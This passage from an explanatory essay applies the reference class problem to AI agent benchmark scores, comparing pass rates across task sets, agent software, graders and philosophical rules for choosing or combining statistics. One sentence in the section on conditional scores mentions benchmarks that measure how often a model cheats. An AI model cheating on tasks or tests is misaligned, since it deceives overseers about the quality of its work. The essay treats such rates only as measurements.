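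Devanesan replies that calling the number a credence does not help the doctor choose it. Devanesan and Fuller agree that the doctor should adopt the 3% if the doctor knows nothing else. But the patient may also be a diabetic, a smoker or an athlete, and each of these classes has its own rate. Devanesan compares this to a patient who takes two drugs. The doctor may know what each drug does alone, but together their effects might add up, cancel out or cause harm. Devanesan argues that no credence would be rational without evidence about the interaction.

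Fuller allowed in a footnote that a doctor with further evidence could treat the 3% as a starting point and update it. But to update on diabetes and smoking together, the doctor has to know how they combine, and Devanesan says this information is missing. Devanesan seems right that the main difficulty is choosing the number. The claim that no credence would be rational is harder to accept, because Devanesan also holds that anyone who has to act needs a credence, and a doctor has to decide whether to prescribe the second drug.

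Devanesan proposes modelling the causes of the outcome and using population frequencies as evidence for the model. In the migration, database work and old code correspond to the two drugs, so the firm should find out why the agent fails on old code. A well-organised database might help if the agent fails for lack of documentation, by supplying some of what is missing, but it could make matters worse if the agent fails because old programs contain unwritten rules, since the agent might corrupt thousands of records before anyone noticed.

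### A score is a probability given a class

The 80% is Pr(pass | a random task from these 500, with this configuration and this grader). The 45% is conditional on the firm's 20 tasks instead, so the two figures do not contradict each other. A manager who says that the agent "has an 80% chance of success" leaves out the conditions, which are needed to judge whether the number applies to the migration. Misbehaviour rates are also conditional, so there is no need to decide whether Gray Swan's benchmark or CheatBench gives Claude Opus 5.5's real rate of cheating.

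How much the choice of class matters depends on the decision. The $20,000 backup, which would prevent a $500,000 loss, is worth buying whenever the probability of failure is above 4%. The firm should therefore buy it whether the pass rate is 45%, 80% or even 90%.

The decision whether to use the agent at all is closer. Suppose a successful migration would save the firm $100,000 compared with hiring a contractor, and a failed one would cost it $150,000 in delays and repairs even with the backup. The agent is worth using if its probability of success is above 0.6. At 0.8 the firm gains $50,000 on average, and at 0.45 it loses $37,500. For this decision the firm has to choose between the classes or find a way to combine them.

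## How far success rates differ between the classes

The firm's 80% and 45% are invented, but researchers have measured gaps at least as wide between real classes of task. Some gave the same agent different kinds of work, some ran the same model in different software, and some asked people to judge work that a program had already passed. Few of these comparisons change only one thing, so a gap often has more than one cause.

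### The same agent on different work

The closest real counterpart to the firm's two figures comes from *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, drawn from projects that experts had already completed in their own jobs. The best configuration tested was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model running in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. It passes 82% of Terminal-Bench, a set of about 100 tasks that an agent does by typing commands, but 23.3% of the 105 tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* that an agent can attempt in the same way.

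The Terminal-Bench tasks take minutes to hours and come from the people who compiled the benchmark, while the new tasks are professional projects that take hours to weeks, many in fields far from programming. The drop of almost 59 points comes from all these differences together, and we can't tell from the two scores how much each one contributes. A manager who grouped both sets as "command-line tasks" could wrongly expect similar results.

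Rates also vary widely inside the new benchmark. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 24.0% of the public tasks overall, 38.1% of the 67 easiest, and none of the 38 hardest. Part of this spread is built into the groups, because Sun and colleagues describe the easiest as work that current agents can partly complete and the hardest as work on which most agents score zero. A firm can't use these groups to forecast how agents will do on its own task, because it would need to know that already to place the task in a group.

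Scores also differ widely between fields, and a firm can tell in advance which field its task is in. Sun and colleagues averaged the scores of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, giving partial credit for partly correct work. Both models scored roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, 50% to 55% in business and law, and below 25% in education. The two models have similar strengths and weaknesses even though they come from different companies. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to training that covers work close to programming far better than specialised professional work.

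A wrong strategy accounted for 30% of the failures of one configuration, Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code software. Missing specialist knowledge accounted for 25%, giving up early for 17% and programming bugs for only 8%. An AI model sorted the failures, so the exact shares are uncertain. If they are roughly right, the billing firm should worry more about whether the agent will understand the billing rules and choose a sensible way to move the records than about whether it can write the code.

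### What agents finish in real use

OpenAI has published success rates for agents on real tasks, so these rates don't have to be inferred from test scores. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By task type, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs (watching for problems while a model trains), 35% for launching those runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

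These figures cover different sets of tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the 46% covers only October, while the 79% and the 25% cover 1 August to 18 October. The 46% also covers only one band of task lengths. If monitoring tasks tend to be short, some of the 54-point gap between monitoring runs and writing code for users is due to task length, not task type.

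Success rates differ less between broader categories. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives OpenAI's rates as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, a range of 26 points.

Suppose an OpenAI researcher wants an agent to write some of the code that runs finished models, a job that would take a person three hours. The agent's estimated chance of success is 46% based on the job's length and 25% based on its type. As with Alfred's two groups, neither class contains the other, and the published percentages don't include the rate for tasks that belong to both.

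Even for OpenAI, the rates describe the tasks its researchers chose to hand over. If researchers keep the jobs they expect an agent to fail, the rate will be higher than it would be for all their work. If they later trust the agents more and hand over harder jobs, the rate could fall while the agents improve. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned, so the rise from 23% in March to 46% in October doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone.

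The commentator Ramez Naam used these figures to argue that popular forecasts overstate what AI can do. The forecasts rely on a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times how long people take to complete each task, then estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds 80% of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts that length at about 9 minutes for real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks. The benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

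Those multiples overstate the gap between the benchmark itself and real work. The long estimates are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not measured by running the current models on METR's tasks. The two sets of estimates may also assume people with different expertise. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume such an expert, that could account for a tenfold difference, leaving a gap of about three or four times, which is still large enough to mislead anyone who plans a week's work around the benchmark figure.

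### The same model in different software

The software that gives a model its tools and instructions is part of the configuration. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, has measured the effect of changing it on SWE-bench Verified. The organisation's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only this software makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with freely available weights.

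On simpler tests, the wording of the instructions now matters less. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, with several prompts and randomness settings. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. A score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about three percentage points, so chance could easily explain a six-point difference. Jo and Wilson found gaps of up to 15 points, but in much smaller models.

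A model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Several companies often rent out access to the same open model, and Epoch AI found that GPQA-Diamond scores differed between hosts for every model it tried. The causes were mostly mundane. Some hosts rejected requests or cut answers short, and one ran a model at the same reasoning level no matter which of the three levels the tester requested. Epoch AI also counted requests that still failed after repeated tries as wrong answers, which it does not normally do for its published scores. The differences therefore reveal little about how well the model reasons, but a customer using one of the worse hosts would have had the same failures.

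Sun and colleagues compared how much the agent software and the model each affect pass rates. When they kept the software OpenClaw and swapped in about a dozen models, pass rates ranged from 4.3% to 21.1%, a spread of 16.8 points. When they kept the model and swapped the software, the spread was 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7. They conclude that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of software.

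That conclusion is weaker than it looks. They compared about twelve models, including some weak ones, with only five software packages for GPT-5.5 and three for Claude Opus 4.7, and a larger and more varied group will usually have a wider spread. Their own results for an older model, GPT-5.4, also show a much larger effect of software:

| Model | Pass rate in Codex | Pass rate in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
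| GPT-5.4 | 7.2% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 21.1% |

Moving GPT-5.4 from Codex to OpenClaw nearly tripled its pass rate, while the same move lowered GPT-5.5's by about three points. The newer model therefore looked more than three times as good as the older one in Codex, but almost equal to it in OpenClaw. The billing firm can't assume that a change in software will affect one model the way it affected another. If it plans to run the agent in its own software, it has to test the agent there.

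### The same work under a different judge

A pass rate also depends on who or what judges the attempts. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes), 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

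To check how consistent the maintainers were, METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

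Both gaps are correct, but they have different uses. The adjusted figure compares the agent with programmers whose work the projects had accepted, so it suits a firm deciding whether an agent could replace a programmer. The unadjusted figure suits a firm estimating how often a reviewer would approve the agent's work at the first attempt, because a reviewer who is strict with everyone will also be strict with the agent.

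The maintainers rejected some patches only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which a firm in a hurry might tolerate. They rejected others for breaking something else or not fixing the problem. Even when METR counted any patch more than 80% of the way to being acceptable as a success, the scores were about half as high as on the tests.

The gap probably doesn't reflect a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after a review. METR also thinks that better prompting could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations of models have since replaced. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

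Even a firm that trusted METR's average would not know how to apply it to an agent that passes 80%. The five models passed the tests on 265 of their 475 attempts, about 56%, so an average drop of 24 points removed roughly 43% of the successes. METR's average is consistent with either subtracting 24 points from the firm's 80%, which gives 56%, or removing the same share of successes, which gives about 45%. The second result matches the firm's own trial only by coincidence.

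OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says that some of the benchmark's tests also reject correct solutions, despite efforts to remove such tests. METR found this less often. In a small check of patches that had failed the tests, it found a valid patch for only one of 27 problems. If wrongful rejections are more common than METR found, the benchmark's scores are too low for some models, and METR's gap between tests and maintainers would need to account for good patches that fail the tests as well as bad patches that pass.

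OpenAI also abandoned the benchmark because its problems come from public projects that many AI developers use as training data. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes that the benchmark uses as reference answers. The billing firm's code is private, so success on those problems may be weak evidence that a model can handle the firm's migration.

A single grader can also produce two quite different percentages, depending on how it treats partly correct work. In one task from Agents' Last Exam, the agent programs a machine tool to cut a metal part. If the tool would collide with something, the score is zero. Otherwise the score is

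0.70 × (share of the surface within 0.3 mm of the correct shape) + 0.30 × (share within 2.0 mm).

An agent that gets 90% of the surface within 0.3 mm and all of it within 2.0 mm scores 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 1.00 = 0.93. That result counts as 0.93 in the average score but as zero in the full pass rate. On the easiest group of tasks, GPT-5.5 in Codex had an average score of 64.7% and a full pass rate of 38.1%. A workshop that can finish a nearly correct part by hand may care more about the average, but a billing migration fails if it keeps only 93% of the customer records.

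### Ranking systems and predicting a level

There is good evidence that benchmark scores often put AI systems in the right order, even when the scores are far from the success rates on some other class of tasks. Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that gives each model a single overall score. Naam describes a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, an extra five points on the index goes with a doubling of METR's measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. This rule could not work if a model's success on one set of tasks were unrelated to its success on another.

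Two sets of tasks from the same benchmark can rank fields similarly but give different pass rates. Sun and colleagues published only about a tenth of their benchmark's tasks, to stop developers from training on the rest. They ran Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code on the full set and compared its pass rate in each group of fields with its rate on the public tasks. The correlation was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. But most groups had higher pass rates on the full set, because the public tasks include all of the hardest ones.

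Sun and colleagues call the public tasks representative because of that correlation, but a high correlation doesn't mean the success rates are accurate. Suppose an agent passes 10%, 20% and 30% of the public tasks in three fields, and 30%, 40% and 50% of all the tasks in those fields. The correlation is 1, yet every public rate is 20 points too low. The public tasks are good evidence of which fields the agent does best in, but weaker evidence of how often it will succeed in each. Similarly, when models were tested on new ImageNet pictures, their scores fell but their ranking didn't change.

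Rankings are most likely to hold when a change of reference class affects every system in much the same way. METR says that its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models, but its data suggest an exception. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had nearly the same test score, passing on 61 and 60 problems. The gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 points for all five models and 20.6 for the four Claude models. If these are simple averages, GPT-5's gap was about 39 points, nearly twice the Claude average. METR also found that GPT-5 wrote noticeably poorer code, which does not lower a model's test score. A firm that reviews code before accepting it could therefore have good reason to prefer one of two models with the same score.

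The rule for partial credit can also change the order. Codex had the highest full pass rate with GPT-5.5, at 24.0% against 23.0% for ALE-Claw, a simple agent that Sun and colleagues built. But ALE-Claw with the same model had the highest average score of any configuration. The one-point difference in pass rates is too small to show which agent is better, and a different mix of tasks could reverse it.

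The billing firm can use a ranking to choose between agents, but not to decide whether to use an agent at all. Suppose another agent passes 70% of the same public tasks. The 80% agent is then probably the better choice for the migration, unless the other agent is better at something the benchmark doesn't measure. But the ranking would be the same whether the two agents' chances on the migration were 0.85 and 0.75 or 0.45 and 0.35. Using an agent is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 0.6, so the firm should use the better agent in the first case and hire the contractor in the second.

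## Rules for choosing or combining classes

The agent is worth using only if its chance of completing the migration is above 0.6, and the firm's two pass rates, 80% and 45%, are on opposite sides of that threshold. Philosophers have proposed several rules for deriving one probability from conflicting rates. The older rules pick a single class and ignore the others, while some later ones combine the rates.

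### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Hans Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Loui (2013), in *Computing Reference Classes*, applies it to an upcoming New York Mets home game with Dwight Gooden pitching and Keith Hernandez batting. A fan knows how often the Mets win at home and how often they win at home when Gooden pitches, but has no figures that take Hernandez into account. Under the rule, the fan should use the win rate for Gooden's home games.

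Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, remarks that most supporters of this rule have relied on its plausibility, and gives an argument based on accuracy. In the earlier example, the agent passes 80% of coding tasks in general but only 60 of the 200 in a rare language. A forecaster who can't tell those 200 apart has to give them all the same probability. Suppose a pass counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and the penalty for each forecast is its squared distance from the result. Forecasting 0.8 for the rare-language tasks then gives an average penalty of 0.46. Forecasting 0.3, their actual pass rate, gives 0.21, the lowest average penalty possible with a single number.

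Thorn proves that the same holds for every "proper" scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they really believe. The result need not hold under other rules. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, the best forecast for the rare-language tasks would be 0. But a rule that rewards people for calling a 30% chance impossible is a poor measure of accuracy, so the restriction to proper rules seems reasonable. A bigger limitation for the firm is that the proof concerns average accuracy over a whole class whose exact rate the forecaster knows, whereas the firm has one migration and a rough estimate from 20 trials.

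Hájek (2007) objects in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that "reliable" is vague. An engineer who accepts the firm's 20 trials as reliable will use 45% and hire the contractor, while one who requires 100 trials will fall back on 80% and use the agent.

Hájek's other objection is that classes often can't be ordered by narrowness. For example, database tasks and tasks in old code overlap, but neither class contains the other. Reichenbach advised drawing no conclusion in such cases until someone has collected statistics on the overlap.

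### Classes that no division would change

Wesley Salmon proposed in 1971 that people should use the broadest homogeneous class. A class is homogeneous if dividing it by any further relevant feature would leave the rate the same in every part. If the agent passes 80% of Python tasks whatever their length, age or author, the firm can use all of its Python results. Narrowing the class to short Python tasks would shrink the sample without improving the estimate.

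In practice, Salmon's rule and Reichenbach's often lead to the same class. As Thorn points out, anyone who finds a subclass with a different rate has shown that the wider class was not homogeneous, and must move to a narrower one.

A finite set of results can't show that a class is homogeneous. Suppose the agent's true pass rate is five percentage points higher on short tasks than on long ones, and the benchmark has 250 of each. Chance alone typically moves the measured gap by about 3.6 points, so the testers could easily miss the difference. They also can't check every combination of features. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 groups, but the benchmark has only 500 tasks. If the testers try several divisions and find no difference, they can conclude only that those divisions probably make no large difference.

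### Classes that have to be excluded

Preferring narrower classes leads to absurd results unless some classes are excluded. Thorn gives the example of Flint, a neighbour's dachshund, and the class made up of Flint and all dachshunds that die before the age of twelve. This class is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and almost none of its members reach twelve, but that is no reason to conclude that Flint will die young.

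The same trick works on the benchmark. A class made up of the migration and the 100 public tasks that the agent failed has a pass rate of at most 1 in 101, while a class made up of the migration and the 400 that the agent passed has a rate of at least 400 in 401. Philosophers call such classes gerrymandered, after electoral districts drawn to produce a particular winner.

In an example adapted from Pollock, at least 90% of birds can fly, and there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises, so at least 9/11 of the creatures that are "birds or sea tortoises" can fly. Herman, a sea tortoise, belongs to this class, but the figure is no reason to expect Herman to fly, because it comes entirely from the birds. Kyburg and Pollock excluded such classes by requiring "projectable" properties, those that support generalising from observed cases to new ones, as "green" does and Goodman's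 "grue" does not. Thorn complains that neither explained how to recognise a projectable property.

Under Thorn's test, a class is unsuitable if the forecaster knows more about the members outside Herman's own group than about a random selection of the same size. Someone could choose an unsuitable class without meaning to mislead. Suppose a salesperson groups the 500 public tasks with 50 billing migrations that nobody has tried, and calls them all "business software tasks". The agent would pass at least 400 of the 550, or about 73%, even if it failed every migration.

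The narrowest class contains only the migration. It is useless for forecasting, even though it isn't gerrymandered, because its pass rate will turn out to be either 0% or 100%. Loui makes the same point about the class of games identical to the Mets' next one, since anyone who knew that class's statistics would already know the result. If narrower classes always took priority, the class with one member would override every other, and statistics could never inform a forecast. A workable rule must therefore sometimes let a broad class with a known rate prevail over a narrow class with an unknown one.

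### A sharp rate for a broad class, a vague one for a narrow class

Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng handled this by giving each class an interval that contains its rate. If one interval lies inside the other, they use the inner one, even if it belongs to the broader class. If neither lies inside the other, the intervals conflict, and the narrower class takes priority. The class containing only the migration has the interval from 0 to 1. Every other interval lies inside that one, so this class never overrides another.

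In the firm's case, suppose the exact rate for coding tasks in general is 0.8. The interval for the firm's own tasks, 0.26 to 0.66, doesn't contain 0.8, so the firm should conclude that the probability is between 0.26 and 0.66. That range includes the break-even point of 0.6, so it doesn't settle whether to use the agent.

Stone's 1987 counterexample raises the same difficulty as the rare language did when the firm knew only that the agent did no better on it than on code in general. In its simplest form, the rate is exactly 0.5 in the broad class and between 0 and 0.5 in the narrow one. The second interval contains the first, so Kyburg and Teng's rule gives 0.5. Thorn gives a version with urns. Of all the balls in one company's urns, 51% are red. Someone is about to draw from one of these urns, which holds 100 balls, and knows that 49 of them are white. The share of red balls in that urn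 is then between 0 and 0.51, and the rule gives 0.51. A gambler who relied on the rule would bet on red, even though most of the balls in the urn are red only if all 51 of the others are.

The philosopher Christian Wallmann objects that the rule is also unstable. If the agent had passed 12 of the firm's 20 tasks, the interval would run from about 0.39 to 0.78. This excludes 0.8, so the firm would adopt the whole interval. With 13 passes, the interval would run from about 0.43 to 0.82, which includes 0.8, so the firm would adopt exactly 0.8. One more success in a small trial should not change the result that much.

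Thorn's alternative is to replace the vague rate with an expected frequency, which is the average of the rates the narrow class might have, weighted by their probabilities:

E[freq(T|R′)] = Σ vᵢ × PROB(freq(T|R′) = vᵢ)

Here R′ is the narrow class and the vᵢ are its possible rates. Thorn finds the weights by counting subsets of the broad class. Suppose the agent passed 80 of 100 coding tasks. Ten of the tasks involved old code, and we know from a damaged log that the agent passed either five or seven of those ten. Among all possible sets of ten from the 100 tasks, those with seven passes outnumber those with five by about 9.7 to 1. The weights are therefore about 0.91 and 0.09, and the expected frequency is 0.91 × 0.7 + 0.09 × 0.5, or about 0.68.

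The method gives a sensible answer to Stone's case, where the expected frequency should be below 0.5. Thorn calculates a value of about 0.465 if the broad class has 1,000 members and the narrow one has 100.

The counting method does worse when the information about the narrow class comes from a sample, as the firm's does. Thorn credits Wallmann with raising this problem. In Thorn's example, a broad class has 10,000 members and a rate of 0.8, and a sample from a narrower class of 1,000 makes it virtually certain that the rate there is between 0.45 and 0.55. The counting method gives 0.5497, almost the top of that range, although the sample suggests a rate near the middle. Thorn accepts that this is implausible, limits the method to ranges that come from complete records, and sketches a way to include samples.

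Wallmann's deeper criticism is that the method compares the narrow class with the wrong groups. Counting all possible subsets treats the old-code tasks as if they were picked at random, and random groups usually have pass rates close to that of the whole. If the agent passes 800 of 1,000 tasks, about 95% of all possible groups of 100 have pass rates between 73% and 87%. But people name a class because they expect it to be different. Smoking rates in the United States vary strongly with age, sex and education, which would be almost impossible if those groups were random.

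Wallmann proposes starting from how rates vary among the classes people actually use, then updating on the sample from the narrow class. Evidence from AI supports this approach. In Agents' Last Exam, average scores differed between fields far more than they would between random groups of tasks. The proposal depends on knowing how the rates vary, which Wallmann leaves to further research.

### Shrinkage

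Statisticians have a simple method that works in this way, called shrinkage. It moves the rate from a small sample part of the way towards the rate for a broader class. The firm treats the public score as if it were a certain number of extra trials on its own tasks, of which the agent passed 80%. If the public score is worth m trials, the estimate is

(9 + 0.8m) / (20 + m)

| Public score worth | Passes out of trials | Estimate |
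|---|---|---|
| 0 trials | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| 10 trials | 17 of 30 | 57% |
| 15 trials | 21 of 35 | 60% |
| 100 trials | 89 of 120 | 74% |
| 500 trials | 409 of 520 | 79% |

In the first row, the benchmark has no weight. In the last, each public task counts as much as one of the firm's own, as it did when all 520 slips went into the same hat. The estimate changes smoothly between these rows, without the jump that Wallmann found in Kyburg and Teng's rule. The public score has less effect on the estimate as the firm collects more trials of its own.

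The weight m expresses how alike the firm judges the two classes to be. In the standard Bayesian version, a weight of m means that the firm expects the agent's pass rates at different companies to vary around 80% with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / (m + 1)). That is about 12 percentage points for a weight of 10, exactly 10 for a weight of 15 and about 4 for a weight of 100. The agent is worth using if the weight is above 15, so the decision depends on whether the firm expects this standard deviation to be below 10 points.

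The firm can't work this out because it has results from only one company, itself. It can rule out very large weights. If the agent's true rate on the firm's code were 80%, it would pass nine or fewer of 20 tasks less than once in a thousand such trials. But the firm can't tell from a single gap whether the weight should be 10, which favours the contractor, or 20, which gives 62.5% and favours the agent. Results from a dozen other companies that had tried the same agent would help far more than another thousand public tasks.

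Those results might also show that the method pulls the estimate towards the wrong number. If the agent averaged 60% at other companies, the firm should shrink its estimate towards 60%, and a weight of 10 would then give 15/30, or 50%.

### Classes that overlap

Shrinkage suits cases where one class contains the other. Suppose instead that the firm has good statistics for two classes that only partly overlap. The agent passes 80% of database tasks and 40% of tasks on old code, but nobody has figures for old database code. A forecaster with many tasks could require the forecasts to match the results in every such class at once, which is called multicalibration, but the firm has only one migration to forecast.

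Kyburg and Teng would take the smallest interval that covers both rates and conclude that the probability is between 0.4 and 0.8. This rules out any probability above or below both rates, which the evidence sometimes supports. Pollock (2011), in *Reasoning defeasibly about probabilities*, imagines a patient who tests positive on two unrelated tests for a disease. The probability of the disease is 0.8 given the first result and 0.75 given the second. Two positive results should make the disease more likely than either does alone, so the probability given both should be above 0.8.

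Pollock's rule gives an answer like that. If r and s are the rates in the two classes and a is the base rate, meaning the rate in a background class that contains both, the combined probability is

Y(r, s | a) = rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs)

For the migration, with r = 0.8, s = 0.4 and a base rate of 0.5, this is 0.16/0.22, or about 0.73. The rule is easier to follow in odds. A base rate of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1. Database tasks have odds of 4 to 1, so being a database task multiplies the odds by 4. Old code has odds of 2 to 3, so it multiplies the odds by 2/3. Applying both gives odds of 8 to 3, which is a probability of about 0.73. With the same base rate, Bernard's two tests give 0.92.

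The combined probability depends heavily on the base rate. If the agent passes 80% of all coding tasks, its 80% on database tasks is no better than its overall rate. The multiplier for database work is then 1, and the combined probability is 0.4, the rate for old code alone. The firm should use the agent at 0.73 but not at 0.4. To choose the base rate, the firm has to choose a background class, so it faces the reference class problem again.

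Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* gives a formula that doesn't need a base rate. Suppose eight of ten database tasks pass, and four of ten tasks on old code pass. Pairing each database task with each old-code task gives 100 pairs. Both tasks pass in 32 pairs and both fail in 12. Thorn keeps only these 44 pairs, because the migration belongs to both classes and can't pass as a database task while failing as an old-code task. The probability is then 32/44, or 0.73 again. Thorn's formula always gives the same result as Pollock's with a base rate of 0.5. Loui had already derived the same formula from Kyburg's system.

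Thorn objects that Pollock's rule gives peculiar answers when base rates are extreme. With two rates of 0.5 and a base rate of 0.01, it gives 0.99. But that is reasonable if each feature independently raises a 1% chance to 50%. Leaving out the base rate, as Thorn's formula does, seems worse. If 80% of all tasks pass, his formula still gives 0.73 for the migration, because it raises the estimate for an 80% pass rate on database work even though that rate is only average.

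Both formulas assume a kind of independence, which Pollock defines exactly. Among the tasks that the agent passes, old code must be as common in database work as it is overall, and the same must be true among the tasks that it fails. The following counts meet both conditions:

| | All tasks | Database | Old code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2,500 | 400 | 200 | 32 |
| Failed | 2,500 | 100 | 300 | 12 |

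Old code makes up 8% of all passes and 12% of all failures. The shares are the same among database tasks, where old code accounts for 32 of the 400 passes. The agent passes 32 of the 44 tasks on old database code, or 73%, as the rule predicts.

Now suppose the agent does well on databases because it reads their documentation, and old databases have none. It might then pass only 4 of those 44 tasks, a true rate of 9%. The totals in the other three columns can stay the same, so the firm would still see rates of 80% and 40% and a base rate of 50%, and Pollock's rule would still give 73%.

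Pollock offered the independence assumption as a default, to be given up when there is evidence against it. In a large enough population, almost all the possible groups with the given rates come close to meeting its conditions. Pollock argued that people who assume independence will therefore tend to be right, and that nobody can ask for a firmer guarantee. But these groups also include arbitrary ones, so Wallmann's objection applies here too. The engineers chose databases and old code because they thought both affect how the agent works, and features like that often affect each other. Missing documentation is a specific reason to doubt independence in this case, so the firm shouldn't rely on the 73%.

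Reichenbach's advice to collect statistics on the overlap is often impractical for a doctor or an insurer, but the firm may be able to follow it with little effort. If it can find or build five small tasks on old database code, it can test the agent on them. An agent with a 73% pass rate on such tasks would fail all five in only about one in 660 such tests, while an agent with a 9% pass rate would fail all five more than 60% of the time.

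## The task mix behind an average, and how to re-weight it

The rules for choosing or combining classes all start from a pass rate for each class. That rate is an average over many tasks, so it depends on how many easy and hard tasks the class contains. A firm that knows this breakdown can recalculate a benchmark score for its own mix of work.

### A mean that describes no task

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat an evaluation as two random steps. The first draws a task from a population, and the second runs the agent on it. The task mix is how often each task is drawn, as a proportion of all draws. The agent's chance of succeeding on a given task is the task-level success probability, which is fixed for a given configuration and grader. The overall chance of success is the average of these probabilities, weighted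 by the task mix.

Their example has only two tasks. The first comes up with probability 0.75, and the agent succeeds on it with probability 0.2. The second comes up with probability 0.25, and the agent succeeds on it with probability 0.8. The mean is

0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35

A customer who only brings the first task will see the agent succeed about one time in five, and a customer who only brings the second will see it succeed four times in five. Neither task has a success probability of 0.35, but that mean is right for someone who doesn't know which task will come up next. Swapping the two weights would raise the mean to 0.65 with no change in the agent.

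Most benchmarks count every task equally, so both scores and measured improvements depend on the mix of tasks their makers included. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks in five settings. The pass rate rose by about nine percentage points on average, but by 14.5 points in banking support and only 3.9 in retail. Even in banking support, 28 of the 104 tasks had a lower pass rate after training.

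### Two sources of error

Suppose testers draw M tasks at random from a population and run the agent N times on each. Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of the resulting pass rate p̄, which has two parts:

Var(p̄) = τ²/M + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/(NM)

Here ρ is a task's success probability, τ² is the variance of ρ across the population, and E means the average over the population. The first part comes from which tasks the testers happened to draw, and the second from chance variation between runs of the same task. Running each task more times shrinks only the second part, while adding more tasks shrinks both.

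In a large population of tasks like the two in the example, in the same proportions, τ² is 0.0675 and the average of ρ(1 − ρ) is 0.16. A tester limited to 1,000 runs might run 100 tasks ten times each, which gives a standard error (the square root of the variance) of 2.9 percentage points. Running 1,000 tasks once each instead reduces it to 1.5 points.

Testers who forget that repeated runs share a task will think their results are more precise than they are. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 results as if they came from 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure was 7.3.

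With one run per task, the two parts always add up to μ(1 − μ)/M, where μ is the mean success probability. For the agent that passed 80% of 500 public tasks, the standard error is therefore about 1.8 points, and a 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either way. Whether repeating the same tasks would narrow this interval depends on how the success probability varies across tasks, which we can't tell from one run of each. Ten runs of each task would narrow it to 1.1 points either way if every task has a success probability of 0.8, but would not narrow it at all if the agent always passes 400 of the tasks and always fails the other 100.

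The interval applies only to a population that the 500 tasks fairly represent. If 70% of the benchmark's tasks are easy but only 20% of the firm's are, more runs or more tasks from the same source will make the estimate more precise for the benchmark's mix, not the firm's.

### Related tasks

The formula also assumes that the testers drew each task independently, but many benchmarks contain families of related tasks. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks in which agents operate apps by tapping and typing. Tasks in the same app share menus and screens, so an agent that can't use the search page may fail a dozen of them for that one reason.

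To see how much this matters, D'Oro and colleagues simulated evaluations with a known true success rate, based on results from DigiWorld, their benchmark of 387 task templates in 15 mobile apps. A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of evaluations. Intervals that accounted only for random variation between runs contained it in 17%. Also accounting for differences in the apps' data, appearance and starting screens raised this to 56%, and only intervals that accounted for the choice of task templates as well reached 95%. Even these intervals apply only to the 15 apps, which D'Oro and colleagues treat as fixed, so they don't give a margin of error for success rates on other apps.

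Coding benchmarks have families too. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 code repositories. Suppose the 500 public tasks in the firm's case also came from 12 projects, in equal numbers, and results on two tasks from the same project had a correlation of just 0.05. If the firm used the score to estimate performance on coding projects in general, the variance of that estimate would be about three times as large as with unrelated tasks. The interval would widen from 3.5 points either way to about six, the same as for a benchmark of about 165 unrelated tasks.

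### Re-weighting, step by step

If the mix is wrong but the benchmark's makers have released results for each task, a firm can correct the mix itself:

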